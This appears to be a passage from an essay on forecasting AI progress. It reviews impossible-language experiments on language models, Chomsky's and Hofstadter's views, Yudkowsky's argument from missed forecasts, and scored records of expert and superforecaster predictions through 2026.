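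Using much the same method, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tried six alterations in each of nine languages. GPT-2 learned the real language better in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. But two of the alterations were mild, one swapping the first and third words of each sentence and the other reversing whole sentences, which keeps the words of each phrase together. GPT-2 learned the real language better in only 4 of those 18 comparisons, but in 24 of the other 36. *Anything Goes?* (2025) also compared languages with one another, and found that models did not separate the real ones as a group from the impossible ones.

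GPT-2's locality bias may only mean that it learns faster when words that help predict each other are close together. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built artificial languages in which the last few symbols (up to eight) didn't help predict the next one. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but took longer when the useful symbols were further away. This suggests that the bias affects how quickly the model learns, not what it can eventually learn.

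All these experiments used small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with larger and newer models. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on altered text than on the matching unaltered text. Model sizes are given as numbers of weights.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
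|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

On reversals and late endings, but not on fixed shuffles, the largest model comes close to the "equal facility" that the essay described. Jia and colleagues attribute the change to size, but Llama and Qwen had learned from vast amounts of ordinary text before the researchers fine-tuned them on the altered versions. Most of the improvement also lies between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, not between the small and large Qwen models. GPT-2 shows a 33% gap for late endings in this study, whereas Kallini and colleagues had found very little difference, so the results evidently depend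 on the details of training.

Even if models did learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, Chomsky's conclusion might not follow. Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-authored the GPT-2 study, argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a learner can be informative without sharing all our limits. Dolphins find prey by sound and sharks by sensing electric fields, but a dolphin scientist could still learn a lot about hunting from sharks. They add that in a 2003 experiment people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Ziv and colleagues note that others cite the same experiment as evidence that people use different parts of the brain for the two.

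Chomsky did not change his view. After reading Marcus's defence, Chomsky emailed him that people can learn impossible languages only "as puzzles", and that the models' flaw was "a matter of principle, irremediable". If the models got better at real languages, he wrote, they would get better at impossible ones too, which would only make the flaw clearer. So no improvement in chatbots' abilities would count against his view of what they show about language. Better experiments on impossible languages could count against it, but those done so far have not settled the question.

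### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter made his best-known mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He speculated that any program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 refuted the idea that such strong chess would be evidence of general intelligence, since the machine could only play chess.

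In January 2018 Hofstadter wrote an essay for The Atlantic on the shallowness of Google Translate. He gave the program a passage about a couple who have his and her versions of everything, including "his car and her car". French uses the same word for "his" and "her" before "car", so a translator has to make the contrast another way. The program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. Hofstadter thought machines could in principle understand language, but that this was still very far off.

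In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in The Economist that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put nonsense questions to GPT-3. They asked, for example, when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and got the answer October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. Other users soon found that it would reject many such questions if they first told it that some might be nonsense, so his test had shown its default behaviour rather than the limits of its ability.

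A year later, in a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023, Hofstadter sounded very different. He said he had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program, and had expected it to take hundreds of years before anything remotely like a human mind appeared. Some programs had begun to give him pause about twenty years earlier, and then programs had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, including chess, Go, translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. He said GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people, but he thought its successors might be "very soon".

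Hofstadter said that part of him thought "soon" meant five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. That gives a range of about 2028 to 2043, but he was expressing alarm more than making a forecast that anyone could score.

Hofstadter was still puzzled by how the models worked. When a language model computes its next word, signals pass through the network only from input to output. He had built his theory of the self on loops, and he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. One answer is that the model adds each word it writes to its input and then processes the whole text again, which creates a loop through the text.

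Hofstadter had worried about AI for years before the interview, which people who warn of fast progress often quote and which can make his change of mind look sudden. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with a meeting at Google in 2014, where Hofstadter told a room of engineers that he was terrified. He was less afraid that machines would take over than that creativity and feeling would prove easy to imitate. A program that wrote convincing imitations of Chopin had shaken him years before. So he already feared that programs like Google Translate and GPT-3 might succeed when he mocked them in print. By 2023 he thought they were succeeding, and much faster than he had expected.

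Hofstadter did not come to admire the models' writing, either. In July 2023, again in The Atlantic, he discussed a text that GPT-4 had produced for a reader, in Hofstadter's voice, about why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He said the text sounded nothing like him and got the story of the book wrong. He was also baffled that so many insightful people wanted opaque computer systems to do their intellectual work for them.

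## Missed forecasts as evidence of fast progress: the argument and the scored record

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned experts' mistakes into an argument in the October 2017 essay that described the Winograd panel. He was answering people who thought AGI was too far away to be worth preparing for.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky started with older technologies. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

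Yudkowsky thought that experts judge how far off something is by how hard it feels. He found three reasons in articles by heads of AI laboratories who put AGI decades away: they did not know how to build it, their current work was already painfully difficult, and the systems they dealt with every day were still stupid. All three describe present tools, which improve over time. He reckoned that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

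That improvement does not make the work feel easier, because researchers at the frontier move on to the next hard problem. They don't see how to reach a milestone until shortly before somebody reaches it, and most find out even later, because the date depends on what the leading team knows. An expert may therefore say "decades away" both when a milestone is fifty years off and when it is two years off, so the statement carries little information.

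Missed forecasts could support the weak conclusion that nobody knows when AGI will come, or the strong one that it is near. Yudkowsky drew the weak one, and wrote that he did not mean that AGI was known to be imminent. He thought that people, enthusiasts and sceptics alike, could rarely make confident predictions more than a year or two ahead. Since he expected no clear warning of AGI, he thought that people who meant to work on its safety should start at once.

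As further evidence he cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked when all *occupations* could be automated, and they gave an even chance within 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later. Even so, forecasts that shift by 77 years with the form of the question are unreliable.

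Yudkowsky was also cautious about what AI's victories show. In his view, people are unsure how much thought a task needs, and the first impressive tasks that computers manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He took Deep Blue's win mainly as a sign that a machine could play chess with methods of little use elsewhere. AlphaGo's methods looked more general to him, so he concluded that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. But he granted that anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy. The same reply can be made about any failed forecast, because the expert may have misjudged the task rather than the pace of AI.

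Others have cited sceptics' mistakes without pointing to dated forecasts. The essayist Gwern Branwen posted excerpts from Hofstadter's 2023 interview on the forum LessWrong and asked in the title whether Hofstadter had changed his mind about deep learning and AI's risks. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, compared Chomsky and his followers to the astronomers who refused to look through Galileo's telescope. So these two cases are better evidence of how well sceptics understood the technology than of how fast it was moving.

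### How a fair record can look biased

Suppose unbiased experts forecast dates for 100 achievements, choosing each date so that the achievement is equally likely to come before or after it. About 50 will come before their forecast dates. Anyone who quotes only those 50 forecasts will have a list in which every forecast was too late.

Such a list can also be dramatic even when no expert has misjudged the odds. Suppose that 100 experts each give a different achievement even odds of arriving within twenty years, and that the chance of success is the same each year. The share of achievements that arrive within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−t/20), or 16% for five years. About 16 of the experts will therefore have said "twenty years" less than five years before the event. After five years, those 16 cases are also the only ones settled.

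One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. The estimate is still informative, because it would be six for a six-sided die. Experts may likewise have some idea of how often their field produces breakthroughs without knowing when the next one will come.

Showing that "decades away" is uninformative would require comparing how often experts say it two years before an event with how often they say it forty years before. The Wright and Fermi examples are evidence only about the first frequency. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "decades" when the event was decades away, but he did not count those cases.

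It is just as easy to list forecasts that were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists.

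The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts Hinton's forecast as missed, along with Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Only one of the five forecasts settled by September 2026 had come true. But the site selects the most prominent predictions, so its list is no more representative than a list of sceptics' missed forecasts.

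### The 2016 survey, scored

A better test is to score every forecast in a set of questions written before the answers were known. The survey that Yudkowsky cited, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), makes this possible because it also asked researchers about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple computer code. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could do it.

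Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what had happened by February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9 of the tasks to be achieved by then, and he judged that 10 had been. Some of those judgements were debatable, and he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

He also gave the experts a *Brier score*, the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability they gave and x is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 in Levermore's corrected table. Some copies of the analysis still show 0.19, his figure before he changed his verdicts on two tasks. Making all the experts' dates 1.5 times as far away would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and bringing them closer by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so the experts were not too slow or too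 fast overall.

The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Six of the ten achieved tasks had a median forecast date of 2026, among them writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Four tasks to which the experts had given at least an even chance had not been achieved: folding laundry, winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, and mastering Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. A writer could make the experts look too sceptical or too optimistic by choosing which of these two groups to cite.

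The good total may have been luck. One reader pointed out that when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, researchers still thought several tasks were about five years away, and ChatGPT could do them within months.

Individuals who score themselves have had similar results. Miles Brundage, who had objected to cherry-picked Go forecasts, reported in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) that his predictions about AI scored 0.22. He did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts and better when he could extrapolate from numbers.

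### Forecasts that were too slow

The clearest evidence that forecasters underestimated AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

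Four of those questions were about what AI could do. One was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did this in July 2025. The other three were about scores on benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened and the resulting squared error.

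| Outcome | Superforecasters | Squared error | Domain experts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups did far worse than they would have by saying 50% every time. Selecting questions after the fact can't explain this, because the organisers had chosen them three years earlier. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

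The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The domain experts predicted $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

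So far, accuracy on these questions does not show whom to believe about the dangers of AI. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Someone who badly underestimated the Olympiad result was about as likely as anyone else to be worried about catastrophe.

Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake about benchmarks. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the first year's results were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible, and that he had underestimated progress too.

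Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical questions about AI. Its users' combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. The users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, so AI got better results from the available computers than they had expected.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better at predicting 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

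| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
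| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The jumps were a little easier to foresee than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24%. Still, people who expected very fast progress were right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and they underestimated the industry's revenue by almost half. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who gave later dates, and people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much the scores matter.

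The evidence for 2026 is more one-sided. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts and superforecasters every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a round that opened on 20 April. Participants forecast the length of the longest software tasks that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

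In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also rated his own forecasts as too slow.

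Some of the forecasts that proved too slow were about AI's ability to forecast. In October 2025, when superforecasters still beat every model, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match them, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought one or two (*How well can large language models predict the future?*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The same institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap had probably closed on the institute's own test by July 2026.

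In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that view in August 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), though he thought it had probably been true when he wrote it. But people have not fallen behind yet. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, by a margin small enough to be luck, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

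### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

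His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward.

Forecasters had not expected that so soon. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of these problems by 2040. As a forecast for 2040, that has a respectable squared error of 0.16, but if the chance was the same every year, it implied only about 6% for the first year. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), posted by the user isinlor.

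Patel argued that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels, since both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He also cited a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because it used AI. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI companies mostly need better training methods, not new theories. He did not argue that AGI must be near because sceptics had been wrong.

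He was not a lifelong sceptic either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models learned poorly on the job, which limited their usefulness. He had moved his estimate by several years, a much smaller change than Hofstadter's.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw the same progress but still forecast a later date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

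They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better without more computers and data. Erdil thought the evidence that it can was too thin, and his median date for the full automation of work was 2040. That spring, the expert panel's median date for AGI had been 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, though its definition of AGI excluded mainly physical work.

Erdil also made predictions that anyone can check within about a year. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had given laundry folding an even chance of being achieved by about the start of 2022.
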